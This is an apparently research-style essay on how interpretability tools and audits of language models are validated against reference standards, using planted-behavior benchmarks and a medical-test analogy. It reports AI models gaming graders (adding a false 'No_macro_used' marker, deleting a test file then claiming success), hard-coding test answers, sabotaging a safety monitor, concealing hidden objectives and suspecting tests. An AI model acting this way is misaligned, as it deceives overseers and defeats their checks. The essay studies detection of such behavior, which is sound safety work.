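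Even inferring the direction of a change requires assuming that sensitivity $s$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ stay the same across conditions. Suppose the model suspects a test in 30% of transcripts and sensitivity is 40%, both before and after a rewrite. If the more natural wording cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 3%, the measured rate drops from 19% to 14% even though the model suspects a test just as often.

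Comparisons between models assume that the investigation was equally sensitive for each. cheema reports that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness in November 2026, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The rise could reflect greater awareness in the model or a more sensitive investigation. The 43% also doesn't measure how often the model was aware of being tested, because a score of 6 requires the tools' output to connect that awareness to a concrete choice. Transcripts where the model noticed the test but didn't act on it can score lower. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behavior.

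### When the model says it aloud

On the blackmail test, the model's own words can serve as a second standard. The model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the rule flagged, which puts an upper limit on the rule's sensitivity. For example, if the model voiced suspicion in 40% of transcripts and the rule flagged 20%, the rule could have caught at most half of those cases.

Sampling explains part of the shortfall. If the model's stated suspicion takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 randomly sampled tokens have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 30. With 300 samples, the number Anthropic later used for Mythos 5, the chance rises to 95%.

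Descriptions of tokens right beside the spoken suspicion showed no sign of it, and more draws would not solve this other problem. The suspicion may leave little trace in those activations, or the NLA may not describe the trace. Either way, a low NLA-measured rate is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing. The spoken cases can't settle how well the NLA detects unspoken suspicion, which may be fainter or take a different form, but a model that openly voices suspicion should be an easy case.

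Another possible standard is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the model can reread everything and reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie. But the answer still doesn't depend on the NLA, so follow-up questions are useful as a comparison.

### Hidden awareness of graders

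A model in training may also reason about how its work will be scored. In one case from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and it put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. NLA descriptions of those tokens presented the variable as a trick to get past code checks. The script shows that the model broke the instruction and added a false marker. Only the descriptions indicate that it was thinking about a grader, although the marker would make little sense unless it was meant to mislead some reader.

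In another case, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, and then reported success. The NLA's descriptions of about 10% of the model's tokens referred to a grader, but the model's written reasoning never did. According to the prompt, most of the model's reward would come from making failing tests pass. The NLA could therefore have picked up the idea of grading from the prompt, even if the model wasn't thinking about grading when it deleted the file.

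For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured grader awareness in a somewhat different version of the model, across many coding environments used in training. It again took 50 random tokens per transcript. A Claude-based grader reviewed the test-related descriptions in context and classified the awareness as nominal (the model merely represents that a grader exists) or exploitative (it considers how to satisfy the grader). Both kinds were more common in environments Anthropic had classed as high-risk for exploiting AI graders, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there.

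That contrast may itself be biased, because the Claude-based grader received a summary of the training environment along with the descriptions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the summary made the environment's risk class apparent. If it did, the grader may have been more likely to report exploitation in high-risk environments.

Anthropic looked for support elsewhere, and the other evidence depends on the NLA to different degrees.

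| Evidence | Uses the NLA? | Uses activations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the same 50 tokens | To sort transcripts into aware and unaware | Yes | Higher scores on transcripts the NLA marked aware |
| SAE features | No | Yes | No usable measurement |
| Monitor of the model's written reasoning | No | No | Flags rose during training, but were far rarer than the NLA's |
| Steering against grader-related directions | No | Yes | Less of three habits of presentation, and lower reward |

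The steering experiment is the best evidence that the model represents graders in a way that affects its behavior. Anthropic built the steering directions from pairs of prompts, such as one saying only that the assistant is writing code and one adding that it will be graded. Subtracting these directions made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. Subtracting the direction from the prompt pair aimed most specifically at exploiting a grader lowered the reward most.

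None of this shows that the NLA's rates are accurate. In a separate experiment, Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common, but NLA-measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also drive the habits. But an NLA that is insensitive to changes in grader awareness would produce the same result.

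### Whether two tools are two pieces of evidence

In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of deception by six, raising its probability from 10% to 40%. If a second tool with the same accuracy also flags the transcript, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, the odds are multiplied by six again and the probability reaches 80%. If the second tool always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 40%.

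SAEs, probes and NLAs are only partly independent checks on one another when they read the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that SAE features and probes, which are simple calculations on the activation, are less able than an NLA to invent things. Agreement between an NLA and an SAE therefore makes invention less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance of errors that come from the activation itself. If an activation represents testing only because the text resembles an exam, both tools can correctly report testing, and a researcher can still wrongly conclude that the model believes it is being tested.

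How researchers interpret disagreement between tools also matters. In the deleted-file case, Anthropic found an SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. It was inclined to trust the NLA because so many of the descriptions mentioned grading, and it suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. The suspicion is plausible, since Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, cite an experiment in which a smaller SAE lacked about a third of the features in a larger one.

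But if agreement counts for the NLA and disagreement counts against the SAE, the comparison can't expose an error in the NLA. Researchers could check whether the SAE has a feature that responds to mentions of graders by running it on text that openly discusses them. If it has no such feature, its failure to find grader awareness elsewhere isn't evidence against the NLA. If a feature does respond to that text but not to the deleted-file transcript, that is evidence against the NLA's account.

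Anthropic compared measures of evaluation awareness more broadly in Mythos 5. It scored audit transcripts with an NLA, with probes, and by asking the model afterward how likely the transcript was to be a test. All three measures distinguished audits from real use and gave higher scores to scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another across individual transcripts.

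A weak correlation between two measures limits how well both can track the same belief. If their errors are independent, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with the belief. A correlation of 0.2 between them would then mean that at least one correlates with the belief at no more than $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Shared errors would lower this limit, because part of the 0.2 would come from the errors. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that evaluation awareness has several aspects and each tool captures a different one, in which case there is no single rate to report.

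The disagreement affects how realistic an audit appears. Some audits start from real Claude Code sessions to make them more realistic. Their probe scores were about the same as those of real sessions, which suggests that the added realism worked, but their NLA scores and follow-up ratings were markedly higher. Measures can also pass the same directional checks, such as the three manipulations for Opus 4.6, and still disagree about which transcripts show awareness, so passing these checks is not evidence of accuracy on individual transcripts.

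Anthropic illustrated unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview with four transcripts that both an NLA and a probe had flagged, after finding that the two tools' results were only weakly correlated overall. Choosing cases where both tools agree is a sensible way to find convincing examples. But like a composite standard that requires two positive results, it leaves out every case where the tools conflict, so the examples can't show how often either tool is right.

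### Features that define what they detect

A tool can also gradually become the standard used to judge it. Suppose a researcher picks the SAE feature that best separates a few labeled examples of deception from honest ones, then uses it to label 2,000 new transcripts. If the feature performs like the tool in the running example, it labels 300 transcripts deceptive and is right about 120 of them. A new probe trained on these labels might reproduce them perfectly and so seem 100% accurate, although only 40% of the transcripts it labels deceptive would actually be deceptive.

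The researcher can then mistake patterns in the feature's errors for facts about deception. For example, a rule based on the highest activation is more likely to flag long transcripts, so the researcher may conclude without good evidence that models deceive more in long conversations. A fresh set of transcripts helps only if the labels come from something other than the feature.

Separate data do help with the choice of feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs at two layers of each of two small language models and split the data into three parts: one to train the SAE, one to decide what each feature means, and one to test that meaning. It defined a feature's meaning simply, as the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor after the feature activated. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common after activation as it was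 overall.

The researchers also tested this criterion on 16 null controls, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features, which should fail because they carry little or no meaning. All 16 failed. To check whether features that passed had the effect their label implied, the researchers removed the contribution of each of the 150 highest-scoring features in each SAE and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that feature's top token in particular. Only 45% of the features passed this test. Among control features with similar activity but different top tokens, 0.5% passed.

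So a high score is informative, but more than half the labels had no support from the intervention. Some of those labels may still be right, because the intervention can miss real effects. The researchers tested it on directions that should influence a given token, and in two of the four setups it often gave the wrong result. In the other two, it detected 90% of the directions, and 40% of the SAE features passed. If it detects real feature effects equally well and raises almost no false alarms, the share of features with real effects in those two setups is about 0.40/0.90, or 44%. The intervention may be less sensitive to the weaker effects of SAE features, in which case the share is higher. A different test, which activated features where they were normally silent, supported 65% of them.

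The results also leave out 195 of the 600 selected features, 191 of them because their token was too rare in the test data. The 45% figure may therefore not apply to features for rare concepts, which are often the ones a safety researcher wants.

Null controls are most valuable when they show that a criterion can't rule anything out. The same study examined a popular score for how similar two models' internal representations are. Researchers may take this score as support for a particular mapping between the representations, but it doesn't depend on the mapping, so replacing the mapping with a randomly rotated one leaves it unchanged. In language models, a criterion that required either a high similarity score or high reconstruction accuracy from the mapping accepted 12 of 20 null candidates, while a test based on interventions rejected all 20.

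### Controlling false discoveries

A search through thousands of features will pick up some that match the labels only by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs, which generates a synthetic twin for each feature. The twin has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then receives both, and the feature's score is its weight in the classifier minus its twin's weight.

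A worthless feature is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin therefore estimates how many worthless ones have won by that margin. The method sets the lowest cutoff $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores} \le -t}{\text{number of scores} \ge t} \le 0.10$$

Enkhbayar used the tool to find features related to positive or negative sentiment in movie reviews. Of the 512 most active features in one layer of a small model, 129 passed by scoring above their twins by a set margin. The formula holds only if at most 11 features scored below their twins by the same margin.

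The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these particular 129 are false. It also depends on a good statistical model of the features, and Enkhbayar generated the twins from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for SAE features because they are often exactly zero. Failing the test doesn't prove that a feature is noise, although the paper describes the other three quarters that way. The only accuracy the paper reports, 77.4%, comes from data used to train the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the features would identify sentiment in new reviews. Even a perfect version of the method would limit only false associations with the labels. If the labels came from another SAE feature, the method would reliably find features that agree with that one.

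### Detecting a behavior and causing it

A feature associated with a behavior can serve as a detector if the association holds in new data, but someone who wants to change the behavior also needs evidence that the feature affects it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested the effect of intervening on those features using 1,755 others. In one example, a model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first for the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

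They prove that more data of the same kind can't close this gap in general. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for an activation $x$. Natural prompts produce activations that vary in some directions but perhaps not in others. Pick a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to all the observed variation, and any observed activation $x_1$, and define

$$F'(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so $F$ and $F'$ give identical outputs on all the data and get identical scores on them. But an intervention that moves the activation by $u$ has effects on $F$ and $F'$ that differ by $\zeta \cdot u$, which can be any size if $u$ has a component outside the observed directions.

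Researchers with access to the model can calculate its local response directly. This calculation correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe fitted to the observed data were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. A feature that detects deception well may therefore be the wrong one to suppress, or may have no effect when removed. Researchers need one reference standard for detection and another for suppression.

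### Circuits found by similar methods

Older interpretability work on circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that together perform a task, had a related problem. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. They used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another prompt and measures how the output changes.

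Conmy and colleagues automated this kind of search the same year. Their algorithm patches the connections between components one at a time and discards those that make little difference. They judged it partly by how well it recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, largely through patching. The algorithm's output could not alter those circuits, so this was not incorporation bias, but the two methods could share errors. For example, a component may have a dormant backup that takes over whenever someone patches it. The output then barely changes, so both the researchers and the algorithm may leave the component out, and their agreement counts as a success. Conmy and colleagues also tested small models built from known programs, where this problem does not arise.

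Lin and Liu say that patching assumes, among other things, that there are no such dormant backups. They argue that interpretability papers often support a causal claim with a validation metric, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, without stating what else must be true for the claim to hold. They want researchers to name their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it failed. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite work in which patching a direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the behavior as expected, but so did activating another direction at right angles to it.

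Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers found none with a section on such assumptions. Five of the papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues, treated a validation metric as causal support without separating the two. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had a section on assumptions, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which aren't enough to tell whether a paper has such a section.

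## Reference standards that do not depend on the tool

In a planted-behavior study, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it, so researchers know the right answer before anyone runs a tool. The model would still have the flaw if an SAE or NLA gave a different output, which means the reference standard doesn't depend on the tool. Researchers have no such answer to look up when the question is whether a model privately suspects it is being tested.

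The label can still be wrong, because training sometimes fails or teaches a model something other than what the researchers intended. They therefore have to confirm the behavior without using the tools they are comparing. Planting also produces only models that have the target condition, so researchers must audit models without it to measure specificity.

### The hidden-objective game

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that imitates how human raters score responses. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through invented documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit its reason for doing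 so. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly.

To confirm the objective, the researchers tested the model on the five errors they had held back and on new ones they introduced only during testing. The model exploited errors it had not practiced exploiting in training. Because these behaviors have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favor them, the result is good evidence for the objective, and it comes from behavior alone.

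Four teams then audited the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. After each team had done an open-ended investigation, the organizers told it about one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and which other behaviors had the same cause. The group that had trained the model graded the answers. The three teams with samples of the training data succeeded. The fourth team had no training data and failed, but it also had only API access to the model, so it couldn't use interpretability tools. Its failure therefore doesn't show how much those tools contributed.

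The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until it found one for reward-model biases, which led to the incriminating documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training documents by similarity of meaning worked equally well with the same prompt. But when the query was an omelette recipe containing chocolate, the search returned only recipes, while SAE features for reward-model biases were active as the model wrote that recipe. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

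### Fifty-six models in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models instead of one, which they built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, made-up citations on AI safety and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. For each behavior, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

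The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them identified the planted behavior. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every audited model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts, such as document openings for the target model to continue, and did not use activations. The most successful of these tools raised the rate to 58.0%. The interpretability tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's activations as a prediction of the next token) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended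 on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Target models | Average effect of the interpretability tools |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, milder training against confession | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Trained on conversations, milder training | Changes by less than one point |
| Trained on documents, stronger training | Falls by 3.5 points |
| Trained on conversations, stronger training | Falls by 3.8 points |

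SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. Steering toward honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because it made models output confessions to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

These rates measure the tool and the agent together. One model cheats by hard-coding answers to programming tests. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better agent might have succeeded with the same SAE output.

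### How independent the AuditBench standard is

Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed each planted behavior by running every model through 50 scenarios designed to bring the behavior out and having a language model score the responses. All 56 models showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. This confirmation used none of the interpretability tools.

It does limit the benchmark to behaviors that show up in conversation if someone asks the right questions, which favors the chat-based tools. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for flaws that conversation doesn't reveal. But the training against confession targeted prompting and prefilling (forcing the first words of the model's answer), not SAEs. That handicaps some of the chat-based tools, so it is hard to tell which tools the comparison favors overall.

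A clearer problem is that the researchers chose settings, such as the SAE's filtering threshold, using 12 of the 56 models and then included those 12 in the results. All 12 had the milder training, and the interpretability tools did best on models trained that way. One of the 12, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, is the main example of an SAE success. The agent identified that bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Tuning probably doesn't fully explain the pattern in the table, because six of the 12 had learned from conversations, and the tools gave no real gain on that type of model.

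The scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviors and always named the same ten would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them, a higher rate than the best tool achieved. The agent didn't have the list, but the example shows that this kind of success rate is a sensitivity that allows at least nine false alarms per model without penalty. AuditBench also can't measure specificity, because all 56 models have a planted behavior and the agent's instructions include this fact.

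A researcher also cannot count every wrong guess as a false alarm, because a model may have real quirks that are not in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. In an earlier version of the benchmark, faulty data also taught many of the models with stronger training to write the user's next message themselves. An auditor who reported this behavior would have been marked wrong for a correct finding. The researchers later found the fault, retrained those models and reran the experiments.

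### Audits that include clean models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a behavioral audit, without interpretability tools, on both sabotaging and clean models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by disabling a safety monitor while claiming to repair it, and included two versions without that training. Language-model graders found flagrant sabotage in all three saboteurs and none in the other two. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to review the results of an automated audit and classified all five correctly.

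Five models are too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity precisely. Finding three saboteurs out of three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true sensitivity as low as 37%, and clearing two clean models out of two is consistent with a specificity as low as 22%. But the design includes both saboteurs and clean models, so a larger version could measure both rates.

Unusually well-behaved clean models also make an audit look better than it is. The two clean models in this study misbehaved in minor ways more often than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with them, only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the automated audit's average scores, and the researcher found the other two by reading individual transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores would have exposed all three if the clean models had been as well behaved as released ones.

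Tests of interpretability tools need clean models that have had harmless extra training similar to the training that planted the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A tool that detects those traces could distinguish the planted models from the original Llama without detecting anything about their flaws. One of the clean models in the sabotage study had this kind of harmless extra training, on documents derived from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

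### When the answer leaks into the tool

A planted answer can still influence the tool. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues built AI agents to play the hidden-objective game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the test model, including the invented documents about reward models, but failed with an SAE trained on data that lacked those documents.

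The SAE had no influence on the label, so this isn't incorporation bias. Instead, the documents that planted the answer influenced the SAE that was supposed to find it. The effect was large enough to make the difference between success and failure. Including the documents in the SAE's training data is fair if the tool is meant for developers who can train an SAE on all their data and who suspect that some of it caused the problem. But the result provides little evidence about flaws that no document describes, such as one that emerges during reinforcement learning.

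Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the contest with an SAE and an NLA trained only on generic text. The SAE no longer reliably helped the agents. Agents with the NLA identified the hidden objective even without access to the training data, but the NLA did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviors.

Unlike the SAE, the NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the test model, which had already learned from the invented documents. Some of its references to "known reward model biases" could therefore come from that learning and not from the activation it was describing. This affects what we can conclude about reading activations, although the comparison is still realistic because a developer auditing a real model would also start from a copy. A useful control would be to run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it still mentioned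 reward-model biases, the references would be weak evidence about what the activations contain.

Knowing the answer also influenced where the researchers looked. They trained both tools on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias in this kind of test model. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The choice of layer probably favors the NLA over chat alone, but not over the SAE, which used the same layer.

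### A rubric that credits the tool's evidence

In the same contest, a language model graded the agents' reports. A report won if it showed that the test model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers had taken the rubric from Bricken and colleagues and found that it scored reports too low when their evidence came from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their judgments. After that they froze it and applied it to every run.

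Their reason is sound, because an agent with no access to training data can't cite any, so a correct answer could be marked down under the old rubric. The model also did have the planted objective, so the clause rewards a true conclusion. However, it makes the grade depend partly on what the tool wrote. Suppose two reports correctly attribute the model's odd behavior to reward-model errors. One quotes an NLA description that calls the chocolate a known reward-model bias, and the other infers the cause from the behavior. The first would win, but the second might not.

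A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Of 100 reports from agents with an NLA, 60 name the right cause, but 50 of those rely on NLA descriptions alone. Of 100 reports from agents with only chat, 40 name the right cause, and 10 of them have evidence that either rubric accepts.

| Grading rule | Agents with an NLA | Agents with only chat |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for evidence from internals | 10% | 10% |
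| Credit for evidence from internals | 60% | 10% |
| Correct cause, whatever the evidence | 60% | 40% |

In the real contest, a typical winning run without training data relied on NLA descriptions, so the clause probably considerably affects the size of the NLA's advantage. Grading the same reports under all three rules would show how much.

The researchers adjusted the rubric to fit the 22 hand-graded reports, so the hand-grading doesn't establish how accurate the grader is. A grader that is wrong about 13% of the time could still agree perfectly with hand-grading on 22 new reports. Freezing the rubric was still worthwhile because it kept the researchers from changing it in response to the later results.

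### Conditions that are hard to plant

Made-up citations are easy to plant and confirm because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Deception is harder to plant and confirm because it depends on what a model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

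They give several reasons. A misleading behavior may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead without considering what the predator thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may also be acting by reflex. A model may also be playing a role. In one benchmark scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a guard lying to the President about a security breach, and it answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so Gemini may not have been lying when it gave the wrong name.

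Training a belief into the model doesn't remove the problem. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to test whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods as for any other model. If they also train it to deny the belief, they lose the most direct evidence. A partial solution is to plant beliefs that affect other behavior.

One reply is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. For many plain facts, researchers can establish what a model believes by asking in many different ways. Smith and colleagues agree that such falsehoods are easier to produce, but argue that role-play and shifting beliefs cause problems here too. The reply is more convincing for stable facts about the world than for a model's statements about its own goals, which are usually what an auditor cares about.

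Another reply is that many auditors don't need to know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) separates a "weak hope", that lie detectors will help auditors find harmful behavior, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. Confirming the planted behavior may be enough for the weak hope. The strong hope requires proof that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and obtaining it is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose.

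### Planting a belief and checking it

Cooney and colleagues tried to meet the higher standard with 13 models that reveal the planted belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One of them believes the user is a woman. It chose feminine forms such as "allée" when translating a user's sentence into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is useful evidence because it depends on the belief without asking about it.

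On these models, two existing detectors that don't read the written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.50 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. A new probe reached 0.65. All three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. A language model judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to choose and check the test models, so the test excluded lies that left no trace in it. This selection favors the judge, but it isn't incorporation bias because the judge's verdicts did not affect the labels.

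The same researchers asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal things and gaming of evaluations. It falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions in three datasets. If the rate were 20% and the answers were independent, an auditor who asked ten such questions would get at least one false confession 89% of the time. A confession from this model is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows how often a clean copy confesses to the same thing.

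AuditBench uses this model, and Sheshadri and colleagues treat confessions made before the training against confessing as additional evidence that the behavior was successfully planted. The false confessions weaken that argument only a little, because AuditBench required a confession to mention the specific planted behavior and the main confirmation came from the 50 scenarios. Anthropic has also released a version of its hidden-objective model built on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on cases unlike its training data. Such tests are more informative than asking the model about its goals.

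### Keeping the tool out of the verdict

Researchers should set the reference standard before they run any tool. For a planted behavior, they should write down how they will confirm the behavior, what counts as finding it, how many guesses an auditor gets and the penalty for a wrong guess. If a language model will grade the reports, they should tune it on reports from a pilot study and measure its accuracy on new ones.

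The auditors should not know whether a model has a flaw, so some models must have none. Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterward they know the answer. AI auditors can repeat it, but they may have learned the answer from published papers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it did not know about the original game.

The grader of the reports should not know which tool the auditor used. An assistant can remove tool names and quoted output from the reports, so that the grader compares only the claims about the model with the planted behavior. A second grader can judge the quality of the evidence separately.

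Transcripts from real use have no planted answer, so a reviewer has to decide each case. The reviewer should see the transcript, the record of the model's actions and any relevant training data, but not the tool's scores or descriptions. The choice of cases should not reveal the tool's result either. A reviewer who receives only flagged transcripts can infer the flag even when it is hidden, so the set has to include unflagged ones.

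A reference standard can include evidence that the tool led investigators to, if people can check that evidence without relying on the tool. The mismatched training examples behind Opus 4.6's answers in Russian would qualify, because anyone can read them without trusting the NLA. But investigators should then search just as hard for evidence about the cases the tool didn't flag.

The reviewer can record one verdict from this file, then read the tool's output and record another. Researchers should report both verdicts but use only the first as the reference standard. If a reviewer calls 20 of 100 transcripts deceptive at first and 28 after seeing the output, the output is the only evidence for the additional eight. Some of these may be real cases that the reviewer missed, so they deserve further investigation. If researchers want to correct the labels, they should also reexamine a random sample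 of the other 92 in the same way, because correcting only those eight would raise the tool's apparent accuracy.

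## When both biases occur in the same study

Investigators often examine a few cases thoroughly and rely on an overall verdict for the rest. If that verdict uses the tool's result, the study can have both biases. Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016) simulated this situation for a test for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*.

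*Cerebrospinal Fluid Biomarkers in Creutzfeldt–Jakob Disease* explains that the test looks for 14-3-3, a protein that dying nerve cells leak into the fluid around the brain. Other acute brain conditions can also produce a positive result. Only examining brain tissue at autopsy settles the diagnosis. For living patients, doctors use a composite that requires rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests, one of which is the 14-3-3 test.

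Published estimates of the 14-3-3 test's specificity differ widely. *Cerebrospinal fluid biomarker supported diagnosis of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease and rapid dementias*, a ten-year study at several centers, lists earlier estimates from 84% to 100%, but a 2012 US study reported 40%. The US study included only patients who had an autopsy, and their doctors and families knew the 14-3-3 result when they decided on the autopsy.

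### One test against three standards

Karch and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients in each of 378 scenarios, varying how common the disease was, how accurate the test and the composite were, and how often patients had autopsies. They ran each scenario 10,000 times and compared the test with three reference standards.

| Reference standard | Error in sensitivity | Error in specificity |
|---|---|---|
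| Autopsy, leaving out everyone else | Close to zero | 7 to 24 points too low |
| Composite diagnosis for everyone | From 26 points too low to 24 too high | Up to 20 points too high |
| Autopsy where available, composite otherwise | Generally too high | 0 to 10 points too high |

The first row is a case of partial verification, which normally makes sensitivity look too high. It didn't here because an autopsy was more likely when the test disagreed with the rest of the diagnosis, which the researchers call discordant verification. They assumed that 40% of patients had an autopsy when the test and the composite were both positive, 20% when both were negative, and 40% to 60% when the two disagreed.

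In the scenario they considered most realistic, 10% of patients have the disease. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the composite scores 90% on both, and 60% of patients with conflicting results have an autopsy. These are the 4,500 patients without the disease:

| 14-3-3 test | Composite | Patients | Autopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 400 | 160 |
| Positive | Negative | 950 | 570 |
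| Negative | Positive | 50 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 3,100 | 620 |

Autopsies cover 54% of the test's false positives but only 21% of its true negatives. Specificity therefore appears to be 650/1,380, or 47%, instead of 70%.

The test also misses 50 of the 500 patients who have the disease. Under the simulation's assumptions, the composite would also miss roughly 28 of these 50, and 20% of those would have an autopsy. It would detect the other 22, and 60% of those would have an autopsy because the test and the composite disagree. About 38% of the patients the test missed would therefore have an autopsy, compared with about 41% of those it detected. Because the two rates are almost equal, the estimated sensitivity is about 91%, close to the true 90%.

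The near-equal autopsy rates explain the result better than the reason Karch and colleagues give, which is that the estimate uses only patients who really have the disease. Sensitivity estimates under ordinary partial verification also use only those patients, and they are still distorted. It was lucky that the autopsy rates were nearly equal in this setting.

### Why sensitivity and specificity need different standards

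In this scenario, 900 patients are positive on the composite, but only 450 of them have the disease. The 14-3-3 test is also positive in 400 of the 450 who don't. Measured against the composite, these 400 false positives count as correct detections, which raises the test's measured sensitivity and specificity.

If researchers lack the information to correct the biases directly, Karch and colleagues recommend using autopsy alone to measure sensitivity and the combined standard to measure specificity. Measuring sensitivity requires a group that contains only diseased patients, which autopsy provides. For specificity, keeping the thousands of healthy patients who never have an autopsy is more important. The composite classifies most of them correctly, and the available autopsies correct some of its errors.

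The composite can also make sensitivity look too low. When the test's specificity is 90%, it is correctly negative for many patients whom the composite wrongly labels as having the disease, and each of those negatives counts as a miss.

The simulation generated the composite's results and the test's results with a fixed correlation of 0.8, rather than building the composite from its parts. It therefore can't separate the effect of incorporation from the effect of shared errors, and its findings may not apply to a test that has less influence on the composite.

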